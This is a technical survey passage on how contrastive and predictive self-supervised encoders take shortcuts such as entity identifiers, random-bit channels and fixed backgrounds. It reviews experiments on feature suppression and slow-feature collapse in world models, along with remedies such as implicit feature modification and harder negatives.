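Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) designed *TraXion* for records of people's visits to places, and also applied it to computer logins and intensive-care records. The model gives the encoder each entity's identity directly, as a learned vector. In the visit data, the input for each event includes the person's vector along with the place, start time, end time and activity. The same vector is also the positive in an InfoNCE loss, which trains the network to use the encoded visit to pick out that person's vector from those of other people in the batch.

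By the reasoning of the previous sections, this gives the model the answer to the pretraining task. Hsu and colleagues defend it by arguing that people have persistent patterns and that some tasks depend on them. Detecting an abnormal visit, for instance, requires information about what is normal for that person, and inferring a friendship requires comparing two people. They argue that a loss based only on predicting nearby events does not penalise an encoder for discarding information about these patterns.

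The encoder also trains on a second task, in which it has to flag visits whose place or time a program has changed. A supermarket visit at three in the morning may be ordinary for a night-shift worker and odd for someone else, so this task can reward the encoder for relating an event to the person's habits.

The results support the design for some purposes. On simulated visits in Los Angeles, TraXion detected inserted visits with an average precision of 0.195, compared with 0.078 for the best competing method. (Average precision is high when true anomalies top the list of alarms.) When Hsu and colleagues retrained the model without the contrastive loss, average precision on simulated data from Berlin fell by 71 percent. The share of next visits in Austin for which the true place was among the model's top ten guesses fell by 47 percent, so knowing who someone is helped the model predict where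 that person would go next.

On the friendship task, the evidence goes against the stated rationale, because the model did best without pretraining. TraXion was also weak at predicting when the next visit would happen. One rival scored two to four times as high on timing but was much worse at predicting the place. The emphasis on identity does not seem to cause the weak timing, since removing the contrastive loss lowered the timing score further.

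Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder could drive the contrastive loss to zero by copying the entity vector from input to output. They argue that the altered-visit task prevents this because it forces the encoder to model place, time and activity together. But the training objective is a sum of two losses, so an encoder could copy the vector to minimize one and model the events to minimize the other. The representation would then contain information about events, but only because of the second task. Hsu and colleagues also trained a version that kept the entity vector as the target but removed it from the input, so the encoder could not copy it directly. This version did worse on every measure they compared. The entity vector is evidently useful as an input, but this result does not show whether the encoder copied it.

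### One representation can hold both

An encoder that learns identity can also learn other information. On the two probes described earlier, the speech encoder of van den Oord and colleagues reached 97.4 percent accuracy on speakers and 64.6 percent on phones from the same representation. Standard acoustic features scored much lower, with 17.6 percent for speakers and 39.7 percent for phones. The speaker classifier did not average over a whole utterance, and the encoder received little more than a second of sound.

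Pretraining captured speaker information more completely than phone information, closing 99 percent of the performance gap between an untrained network and a fully supervised one for speakers and 79 percent for phones. Part of the shortfall on phones comes from the limits of a linear probe.

So a high score on an identity probe does not prove that an encoder has taken a shortcut. The identifier must also have replaced information the task needs, and only a second probe, for that information, can show this. Phone classification is a lenient second probe. Phones change within a recording, unlike a static identifier, but an encoder can recognise the sound at one moment without representing how a sentence unfolds. The training setup also raised phone accuracy. Some negatives came from the anchor's own recording, and accuracy fell to 57.3 percent when van den Oord and colleagues left those out.

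### Hard cases for the concept

An encoder can match windows from account 4417 by the account number or by a spending habit. An arbitrary number is useful only for recognising that account again. A habit of buying coffee at eight each morning may also be related to the customer's age or income, and what a model learns from it can apply to other customers. Some recorded identifiers are partly informative in this way. In the corporate data that Babaev and colleagues used, the first letters of a company's identifier encode its region and line of business. Knowing whether an identifier is explicit or implicit is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a shortcut, because that also depends on the task. The coffee habit is legitimate evidence for predicting age, but it can be as much of a shortcut as the account number when the goal is to detect a sudden change in behaviour.

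A count of event types identifies a client without any record of order. The CoLES experiments do not directly test whether order matters, because every slicing method that Babaev and colleagues compared keeps the events in sequence. Their hand-made features, which are sums, averages and counts that ignore order, offer indirect evidence. These features predicted age group from card payments with 63.1 percent accuracy, against 63.8 percent for CoLES. On shop purchases they did slightly better than CoLES, with 54.7 percent against 53.9. Osin and colleagues tested order more directly by training a recurrent network from scratch on shuffled events without timestamps. Its accuracy on the same two kinds of data did not fall significantly.

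A count of event types, then, contains most of the information useful for predicting age. It would leave out the timing of purchases, which is important for detecting fraud on account 9051. Two electronics purchases add two to the count whether they happened two minutes or two weeks apart.

Harder negatives might push an encoder beyond counts. CoLES selects negatives from other clients whose vectors currently lie closest to the anchor. This raised accuracy on age group to 63.9 percent, from 62.6 percent with random negatives. If two clients have the same mix of purchases, the encoder needs some other feature to separate them. That feature might be order, but it might equally be another constant, such as the usual amount.

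Entities outside the training data are a different problem. Babaev and colleagues trained their retail encoder on 5 million clients, and the bank then applied its encoders to data covering more than 90 million cards. CoLES can encode new clients because it computes each vector from the events and does not store a list of clients. TraXion stores a table of patients, so a new patient has no entry. Hsu and colleagues therefore could not use the entity vector as an input when predicting deaths in intensive care, where all the test patients were new. TraXion still beat the best rival on seven of eight measures, so an encoder trained to recognise particular patients can evidently learn things that apply to others.

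### Telling the shortcut apart from similar problems

Leakage between training and test data makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a bank trains a fraud classifier on frozen vectors, with some windows from account 9051 in the training set and others in the test set. If most windows from that account have the same label, the classifier can recognise the account and repeat the label. Repeating the evaluation with an entity-disjoint split detects this, because a score that depended on leakage will fall. A new split cannot repair an encoder that has learned identity in place of dynamics, because the encoder still lacks the dynamics. The two problems can occur together, since a representation rich in identity makes leaked labels easier to exploit.

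An entity-disjoint split does not catch every link between entities and labels. If most of the fraud in the payments log came from city 07, a classifier could rely on the city code and still do well on new accounts. This is confounding, as in the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. It comes from the labelled data, whereas the pretraining shortcut arises before any labels are used. To tell the two problems apart, the bank can keep the encoder frozen, then retrain and test the classifier on data in which every account has equal numbers of fraudulent and ordinary windows, so that neither account nor city predicts the label. If the classifier can still learn to detect fraud, the encoder had represented the relevant behaviour. If it cannot, the encoder has either lost that behaviour or represented it in a form the classifier cannot use.

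Representation collapse means that the encoder gives every input nearly the same vector. Comparing how much vectors vary within an account and between accounts distinguishes collapse from reliance on the account number. After a collapse, both kinds of variation are close to zero. If the encoder reads only the account number, its vectors don't vary within an account but vary substantially between accounts. The margin loss in CoLES guards against collapse by pushing negatives apart, but it also pulls positives together, which rewards the encoder for mapping all the windows of one account to a single point.

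Memorisation of training entities is the problem most easily confused with the shortcut, because in both cases the encoder recognises who produced the data. Babaev and colleagues considered one form of it. Their random slices can overlap, so an encoder might memorise the events two slices share instead of learning something more general about the client. In their tests, slices that could overlap nevertheless gave better results than separate ones on all four datasets, with 63.9 against 61.9 percent on age group. A more general test measures how well the encoder matches windows from accounts that were absent from pretraining. Accuracy will drop towards chance if the encoder has memorised the training accounts, whereas it will stay high if the encoder matches by voice, habit or some other implicit identifier, because new entities have those too. High accuracy on new entities therefore rules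 out memorisation but not the identity shortcut.

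## How an easy feature keeps other features from being learned

When either of two features could solve the matching task, the network tends to learn the one it can use more easily, which leaves little pressure to learn the other. *Feature Dropout* (2022) traces this idea, called feature suppression, to 2020 work by Hermann and Lampinen. In the payments log, an encoder that has learned the account number may never learn the order of purchases, although learning both would lower the loss slightly.

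### Two features competing for one loss

A deliberately simple model shows the mechanism. Suppose that the logarithm of the positive's score exceeds that of every negative by

$$s=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2.$$

Each of the two features has a weight $u_i$, which starts at zero, and a value $\alpha_i$, which measures how readily the network picks up the feature. Gradient descent on InfoNCE raises $u_i$ at a rate proportional to $\alpha_i(1-P^{+})$, where $P^{+}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the positive. Feature $i$ therefore contributes to the score $s$ in proportion to $\alpha_i^2$. If the network picks up the account number ten times as readily as the order of purchases, the account number contributes a hundred times as much to the score.

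With 256 candidates, $P^{+}$ reaches 99 percent when $s$ is 10.1, and the order of purchases contributes 0.10 of that. Without the account number, the encoder at that point would give the positive a probability of 0.43 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for guessing. Both weights continue to grow, but about a hundred times more slowly than at the start, because $1-P^{+}$ has fallen from 0.996 to 0.01. If the account number had been missing from the start, the same encoder would have reached 99 percent using order alone, in about a hundred times as many steps.

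Real networks have many layers and don't learn features independently, so the numbers are only illustrative, but ease of learning can be measured. Robinson and colleagues worked with Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, and found that a linear probe could read colour accurately from an encoder with random weights. Contrastive training also favoured colour when the matching task was easy. The general tendency of gradient-based training to settle on simple solutions is called simplicity bias.

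### A random integer as a pure identifier

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested suppression with an identifier that has no other content. They gave each image a random integer, written in binary as extra channels alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. They then trained encoders with SimCLR, which uses two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of one image as a positive pair and copies of other images as negatives. The cropping and recolouring left the extra channels unchanged, so both copies kept the same integer. The integer in this dataset, called RandBit, identifies an image the way an account number identifies an account.

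As Chen and colleagues added more bits to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a linear probe for the class fell quickly. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. The bit count overstates the information needed, because some images received the same integer by chance. By comparison, an account number carries 13.3 bits if there are 10,000 accounts. Accuracy fell in the same way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

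Larger batches did not prevent the decline, nor did other contrastive losses or momentum contrast, which stores earlier negatives. A lower temperature helped slightly but also reduced accuracy when no bits were added.

The formula used earlier for the payments log shows why increasing the batch size helps little. In a batch of 1,024 images, each anchor has 2,046 negatives. If the encoder reads only a 15-bit integer, chance matches leave a loss of about 0.03 nats, down from an initial 7.6. Doubling the batch roughly doubles this loss, and adding one bit to the integer halves it. Chen and colleagues saw the same relation when they trained on images made only of random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads vectors apart. This part stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required an exponentially larger batch. They estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of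 more than a billion.

In preliminary tests, BYOL, which uses positive pairs but no negatives, also suffered from suppression. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, lost far less accuracy on the digits. An encoder can match images using only the bits, but to reconstruct an image it must also represent the picture.

### Digits over photographs

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the integer with a visible feature, a handwritten digit copied to nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before the usual random crops. They controlled how informative the digits were by varying the number of distinct digit images in the training set. As that number rose, SimCLR's representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Batch size had a negligible effect. A network trained with object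 labels kept nearly the same accuracy throughout, so the digits had not hidden the objects.

Size alone can also determine which feature an encoder learns. Chen and colleagues placed two digits on one canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy on the small digit. An untrained network scored about 16.5 percent.

| Side of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
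|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

Temperature had a much larger effect here than in RandBit, but tuning it only postponed the collapse. Features do not always interfere with each other, however. When all the digits were the same size, SimCLR learned just as well from canvases of eight digits as from canvases of one. One set of detectors can recognize all eight digits, which may be why none of them kept the others from being learned.

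In ordinary photographs, the colour distribution is a natural counterpart of the integer, because two crops of one picture usually share it. SimCLR learns much worse representations without random colour changes during training. *Feature Dropout* argues that augmentations of this kind may work by stopping one feature from suppressing others, as well as by teaching the encoder what to ignore. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, object that hand-designed augmentations do not work for every dataset and task. They fail in particular when one attribute suppresses another and the user needs both.

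### Why a lower loss can mean a worse representation

Suppression is not simply a sign that training stopped too early. As the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss, less a constant that depends on that number, approaches

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^{+})\rVert^{2}+\mathbb{E}_{x^{+}}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\,e^{f(x^{+})^{\top}f(x^{-})/\tau},$$

where $f$ is an encoder whose outputs have length one. The first term is zero when positives coincide. The second is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Now suppose that colour and shape each take values spread evenly over such a sphere, independently of each other, and that both survive augmentation. An encoder that outputs only the colour minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only the shape. This is why the lowest loss is compatible with ignoring a feature, as Robinson and colleagues proved.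 *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates their analysis, attributes the suppression to the second term, and proposes relaxing that term with a method from optimal transport.

Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders on Trifeature with different settings and compared each one's loss with the errors of linear probes. Probes on encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits, those with a lower loss were likewise better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects. Choosing among these encoders by pretraining loss would have favoured the ones that relied most on the easy feature.

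Harder negatives change which features an encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature and by favouring negatives that the encoder already represented as similar to the anchor. Both changes improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. If an encoder matches images by colour, its hardest negatives are images of the same colour, and it can reject them only by using another feature. But as described earlier, training on negatives that share a feature also suppresses that feature, so the encoder represents colour less well as it learns shape and texture.

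Harder training material does not always improve contrastive learning. *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that removing certain hard-to-learn examples improved performance on several benchmarks, and derives error bounds consistent with this result.

### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. The method changes the encoded vectors and leaves the input alone. It moves the positive's vector away from the anchor and the negatives' vectors towards it, which weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. The worst such change within a distance $\varepsilon$ has an exact solution, and the loss becomes

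$$\ell_{\varepsilon}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{i}\exp\frac{v^{\top}v_i^{-}-v^{\top}v^{+}+2\varepsilon}{\tau}\Bigr).$$

Training then minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

In the two-feature model, a temperature of 0.05 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would reduce the positive's advantage by 4 nats. An encoder that had assigned the positive a probability of 99 percent would assign it 64 percent. The factor $1-P^{+}$ would rise from 0.01 to 0.36, so both features would receive a useful gradient again.

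On Trifeature, the method improved probe results for colour, shape and texture simultaneously at all three temperatures tested. Gains on more realistic data were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4 to 81.1 percent. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615, though Robinson and colleagues note that not every improvement on the scans was statistically significant.

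The method has a weakness when the shortcut is a perfect identifier. The modified loss requires a wider gap between the positive and the negatives, but an encoder can widen it by relying more on the same identifier. Robinson and colleagues did not test an identifier that could separate every item on its own.

### Simplicity bias and the size of the representation

If many encoders reach the lowest loss, something other than the loss must determine which one is learned. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed the encoder with the smallest weights, which they define as the simplest. Their theory covers linear encoders trained with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE that penalises squared inner products between the embeddings of negative pairs.

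Each example in the model has a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of many irrelevant features (such as a grass background) and some noise. There are $K$ features in all, and the encoder has $p\le K$ outputs. The theorem uses a list containing the variance of every feature over the whole dataset, plus a constant entry of 1. A feature's variance measures how well it tells examples apart. If the class feature's variance is not among the $p$ largest entries, then with high probability the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights does not represent the class at all, even though another encoder with the same loss does. In simulations with gradient descent, the linear encoder's response to the class feature fell once an irrelevant feature had the larger variance.

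The theorem suggests that a larger representation would help, and Xue and colleagues tested this on RandBit. On handwritten digits, more random bits made suppression worse and a larger representation reduced it. On CIFAR-10 with two random bits, widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the ten classes from 34.4 to 76.7 percent. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 38.5 percent. Widening a network also increases its capacity in other ways, so these two comparisons do not isolate the effect of representation size.

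A larger representation did not help when the digits carried 15 random bits, and a second theorem explains why. It assumes that there are so many irrelevant features that almost every example has its own, and that augmentation preserves this feature exactly while slightly disturbing the class. The solution with the smallest weights then does not encode the class, however large the representation is. An account number that remains in both windows closely fits these assumptions. For such an identifier, the theory suggests that a longer vector would not help and that the identifier itself should be disrupted.

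Adding a supervised contrastive loss, which uses labels to treat all examples of a class as positives, also helped, raising accuracy on the RandBit digits from 61.2 to 79.4 percent. But when Xue and colleagues used this loss alone on CIFAR-100, with 20 broad classes as labels, accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell. A network can therefore learn a feature and later lose it, which the two-feature model does not allow for.

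Xue and colleagues only conjecture that simplicity bias explains these results. Their theorems describe the solution with the smallest weights, and researchers still dispute whether gradient descent finds that solution in problems of this type.

### Meaningless numbers on images and captions

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to models that match images with text. They gave every image in two captioned datasets its own number, printed it across the top of the image in handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of each caption, leaving the original image content and wording available. They then used InfoNCE to train CLIP, already pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images, and VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch.

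When the test items also carried matching numbers, both models retrieved captions and images perfectly. The table shows the scores when the test items had no numbers. Each score is the sum of six retrieval rates, so 600 is perfect. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With latent target decoding | With implicit feature modification |
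|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ had learned essentially nothing about the pictures, judging by its Flickr30k scores, which are about what random ordering would give. CLIP scored lower after fine-tuning than before, so fine-tuning had damaged an ability the model already had.

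Two controls support the explanation. Bleeker and colleagues first put numbers on only the images or only the captions, which made the numbers useless for matching. CLIP's scores did not fall, and those of VSE++ fell slightly at most, so the mere presence of the digits did little harm. They then varied how many distinct numbers were used. A single number shared by every pair had no effect on CLIP, but retrieval tested without numbers worsened as more distinct numbers were used. These experiments are better evidence than the paper's theorem that InfoNCE discards caption details, because the theorem assumes that training keeps only the minimum information needed for matching.

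Latent target decoding also trains the model to reconstruct a summary of the caption, supplied by a separate language model, from the caption's vector. This recovered about a quarter of what CLIP had lost on each dataset. For VSE++, it recovered two thirds on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO. Implicit feature modification recovered about half of what CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, but did not help VSE++. This difference fits the weakness described earlier, because CLIP already had other features that a renewed gradient could preserve, whereas VSE++ had only the numbers and could satisfy the stricter training loss by separating them further.

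### How far suppression depends on the method

The choice of contrastive method greatly affects how well the other features are learned, even on the same data. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, combined CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits as a fourth image channel. A linear probe identified the photograph's class 10 percent of the time after SimCLR training, which is chance level, and 77 percent of the time after training with MoCo-v2, a version of momentum contrast. Both encoders recognised the digits almost perfectly. On Trifeature, accuracy on shape was 44 percent with SimCLR and 85 percent with MoCo-v2.

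One remedy trains several encoders in turn. After each stage, a clustering algorithm groups the data by the features learned so far, and the next encoder's negatives all come from the anchor's own group. Each encoder may drop the features that its negatives share, so the final representation joins the outputs of all stages. On a benchmark of visual details that CLIP often misses, such as which way an animal faces, average accuracy rose from 20.0 to 32.6 percent. The benchmark does not distinguish details that an easier feature had suppressed from details that the captions had seldom mentioned.

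Researchers also disagree about what counts as suppression. By Robinson and colleagues' definition, given earlier, an encoder has not suppressed a feature if even a faint trace of it remains in the outputs. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a list of target features and call it suppression if a linear readout cannot recover every one exactly. By this definition, almost any imperfect encoder would show suppression, even without a competing feature. The experiments with controlled features avoid both extremes by measuring how far a probe's accuracy on one feature falls as a competing feature becomes more informative.

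Wu and colleagues train an encoder to maximise the variation between items relative to the variation between two views of one item. In a simulation, two coordinates determined an item's class and 16 others were random noise. The noise largely persisted between views, so it identified individual items. In a single reported run, a simple classifier reached 85.3 percent accuracy using their representation and 58.0 percent using SimCLR's. In a test on leukaemia diagnosis, their method classified 18 of 24 patients correctly and SimCLR classified 16, a difference too small to show which method is better.

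The theory guarantees recovery of the directions that stay most consistent between views, provided that these stand out clearly from the rest. An account number shared by both windows is perfectly consistent, and 10,000 possible values yield 9,999 independent directions of this kind. These could fill a 256-number representation and leave no room for the order of purchases, so the theory does not guarantee protection against an exact identifier.

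### What the negatives make necessary

The experiments on RandBit and on numbered captions added artificial features, but Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, found a similar conflict in ordinary training data. The model learned to match audio clips with captions through contrastive training. After Tonmoy added a large collection of recordings of spoken words, the model's accuracy at recognising 35 keywords rose from 13.3 to 89.4 percent, while its accuracy at recognising emotion in speech fell from 34.8 to 21.1 percent. The model could match these recordings with their captions from the words alone, without using the tone of voice.

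Tonmoy collected 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter, but fine-tuning on them barely changed emotion accuracy. A caption that mentioned a man yelling might also mention ducks in the background, and the ducks were enough to identify the clip. By contrast, fine-tuning on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different emotions raised accuracy to 50.8 percent.

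Tonmoy then kept the 29,428 clips and changed only what the encoder had to distinguish. Grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch did not raise emotion accuracy, which was 22.2 percent compared with 23.1 percent for random batches. Replacing the 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice raised emotion accuracy from 22.1 to 31.0 percent, averaged over three runs. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0 to 90.3 percent.

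The new captions closely resemble emotion labels, as Tonmoy acknowledges, so this intervention is partly supervised training. The main emotion test used actors speaking fixed sentences, and on a second test with improvised speech, the score rose only from 20.4 to 22.3 percent. All the results come from one base model.

Similar scenes fail as negatives because they still differ from the anchor in small ways, and those differences can be enough to solve the task. The same problem can arise with identifiers. In the payments log, a designer could fill each batch with accounts that have nearly identical purchase histories, but each account would still have its own number.

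## Fixed backgrounds in video and world models

In video, the background often acts as the identifier. An encoder can match two clips of one recording by the room they show and ignore what the people in it are doing. World models, which predict how a scene will change so that a robot or other agent can plan its actions, have the same weakness, even though many of them learn without negatives.

### Slow features and the background

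In 2002 Wiskott and Sejnowski proposed slow feature analysis, a method that looks for features that change slowly over time. Individual pixels flicker as a person crosses a room, whereas the facts worth knowing, such as who the person is and roughly where they are, change gradually. Van den Oord and colleagues had the same aim for contrastive pretraining. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity that slow feature analysis minimises for a feature $f$ of the observations $o_t$:

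$$\varrho(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(f(o_{t+1})-f(o_t)\bigr)^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(f)=1.$$

The variance condition rules out features that have the same value everywhere. In a single long recording, this includes the background. But in a collection of recordings with different backgrounds, the background varies between recordings but not within one. It then meets the condition with $\varrho=0$, the lowest and best possible value, while anything that moves has a higher $\varrho$.

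### A moving dot on a noisy background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this on very simple videos. Each episode has 17 images of 28 by 28 pixels, showing a blurred dot inside a square. The dot moves by up to 0.14 of the square's width between images, and the data include the 16 moves as actions. The researchers overlaid the dot with either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph, at various levels of brightness. This noise changed with every image in one condition and only between episodes in the other, which made it a static identifier in the second condition.

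An encoder turned the first image into 512 numbers. A recurrent network, the predictor, then took in the actions one at a time and predicted the representation of each later image. Sobal and colleagues compared four ways of training the two networks on a million episodes:

- SimCLR used InfoNCE. The predicted and actual representations of one image formed the positive pair, and the negatives came from other episodes.
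- VICReg used no negatives. It minimised the prediction error and added penalties that keep the representations from all becoming alike.
- Reconstruction trained a third network to redraw the images from the predicted representations.
- Inverse dynamics trained a linear layer to work out the action from the representations of two consecutive images.

They then froze the networks and fitted a linear probe to recover the dot's position at all 17 steps from the predicted representations. To do well, a model needed to represent the dot's starting position and update it with each action.

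All four methods performed well without noise and with noise that changed with every image. When the noise was fixed, SimCLR and VICReg failed with both random pixels and photographs. Reconstruction performed well in every condition as long as the noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics performed well throughout. Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random settings for every type and level of noise and kept the best, so poor tuning does not explain the failures. Noise of the same brightness that changed with every image did not cause these failures, so the fixed noise was not simply hiding the dot. Gulati and Nemenman later reproduced the failure and avoided it by changing the negatives.

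A second experiment replaced the noise with objects. Each image had three dots in separate colour channels. The recorded actions moved one dot, unrecorded actions moved another, and the third stayed still throughout the episode. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error for each dot.

| Training method | Dot moved by recorded actions | Dot moved by unrecorded actions | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
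| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained networks | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Sobal and colleagues conclude that SimCLR and VICReg captured only the stationary dot. This is clearly true of VICReg, which located the action-controlled dot less accurately than untrained networks did. SimCLR seems to have captured more. Even a network trained on the true positions had an error of 0.180 on the other moving dot, because its input showed where that dot started but not how it moved. SimCLR had a similar error on both moving dots, which suggests that it roughly encoded their starting points and made little use of the actions.

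### Why copying the noise is a perfect solution

Suppose that the fixed noise contains $D$ independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the encoder copies them into its output $s$. Every image in an episode then has the same representation. If the predictor ignores the action and returns its input unchanged, all three parts of the VICReg loss are zero:

- The prediction error is $\lVert s-s\rVert^2=0$.
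- The variance penalty averages $\max(0,\gamma-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s_j)})$ over the coordinates $j$. It is zero once $\sigma$ is at least the target $\gamma$, because the noise differs between the episodes in a batch.
- The covariance penalty is zero in a large batch because the noise values are independent of each other.

The same encoder is optimal for SimCLR with unlimited negatives because it meets both conditions described earlier for the lowest InfoNCE loss. It copies the fixed noise, so positives have identical embeddings, and the noise is Gaussian, so the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere when scaled to length one.

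Both of these models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which train an encoder and a predictor together to predict the representation of the next observation rather than its pixels. To avoid collapse, a JEPA also needs something that keeps representations apart, such as negatives or the VICReg penalties.

These safeguards require representations to differ across a batch, and an encoder can meet that requirement by representing only the background. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any penalty that depends only on how single representations are distributed over the whole dataset. Their construction assigns each background a number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and maps that number to a representation so that the representations follow the distribution with the lowest penalty. Every frame of an episode gets the same representation, so a predictor that copies its input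 makes no error. The proof assumes endlessly varied backgrounds, but a batch drawn from a large finite collection would look much the same. The construction fails when every episode has the same background.

One of the penalties it covers is SIGReg, which pushes representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a recent JEPA world model, uses SIGReg. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) applied the fixed noise of Sobal and colleagues to LeWM on a task in which a robot moves a block. Linear probes could recover the positions of the robot's hand and the block when there was no noise, but could recover neither when the noise was present.

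*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) notes that when a model represents an image as a grid of patches, the prediction loss is averaged over all of them, and most show background that barely changes. The model can therefore lower the loss without predicting the few patches where something moves.

### Does training prefer the collapsed solution?

Zhang and colleagues point out that the copied-noise argument shows only that such a solution exists, not that the objective favours it. They call the outcome slow-feature collapse, meaning that representations differ between episodes but stay constant within each one.

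To compare encoders, they give each one the best possible predictor. If $\xi_t$ is the complete state of the scene and $a_t$ the action, then for an encoder $E$ the remaining error satisfies

$$\min_{F}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E(o_{t+1})\mid \xi_t,a_t\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the variation in the next representation that is unpredictable even with full knowledge of the present. It is zero for an encoder that reads the background and positive for one that reads a moving object whose path is partly random, so the objective ranks the background above such an object. But a robot arm that follows its commands exactly is also perfectly predictable. In that case, the theorem implies that collapse is one of several equally good solutions, and which one the encoder learns depends on how training proceeds.

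Zhang and colleagues trained LeWM-style models on DROID, a set of 74,530 recorded episodes in which people steer a robot arm. The scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. They tested SIGReg at five strengths, training three models at each. All fifteen models collapsed, in the sense that replacing the true actions with those of another episode changed the predictions by less than 5 percent. Applying SIGReg jointly to all the frames in a batch, which in theory penalises repeated representations, only delayed the collapse.

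They also tried adding a term that rewards change directly by pushing consecutive representations apart. Under their analysis, a feature is favored over the background when the unpredictable share of its motion is smaller than the weight on this term. In a healthy model that share was about 51 percent, so a weight slightly above 0.5 should have worked best. In the table of results, a planning score of 0 means the arm stays still, and 100 means it follows the human operator's path.

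| Training objective | Share of variation that lies within episodes | Final planning score |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg at its strongest | 1% | −81 |
| With repulsion, weight 0.05 | 17% | 2 |
| With repulsion, weight 0.5 | 84% | −15 |
| With repulsion, weight 5 | 92% | −6 |
| With inverse dynamics instead | 12% | 31 |

Repulsion stopped the collapse, but it rewarded any change, including unpredictable change, and the weight closest to the theoretical optimum gave the worst of the three results. Only 12 percent of the best model's variation was within episodes. Representing dynamics therefore requires some variation within episodes, but a large amount does not indicate success. Zhang and colleagues computed the planning scores by comparing planned paths with recorded ones on 16 held-out clips, without running a robot.

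### Features selected as sets

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue against judging features individually by how slowly or predictably they change. A traffic light may change unpredictably, yet its current colour helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. An encoder that represents the cyclist may therefore gain from representing the light too.

In their account, the regulariser fixes how much information a representation can hold. Call a set of features $S$ feasible if its values, $Y_t(S)$, fill that capacity exactly. An ideally trained encoder represents the feasible set whose present values give the most information about its own next values:

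$$S^\star\in\arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\bigl(Y_t(S);Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr).$$

Since every feasible set has the same entropy, this is the same as minimising

$$H\bigl(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\bigr)+I\bigl(X_t;Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\bigr),$$

where $X_t$ is the whole current observation. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with everything in view. The second is what the observation could have told the encoder about the set's future but the set itself leaves out. A randomly changing light adds to the first term, but including it can reduce the second by more.

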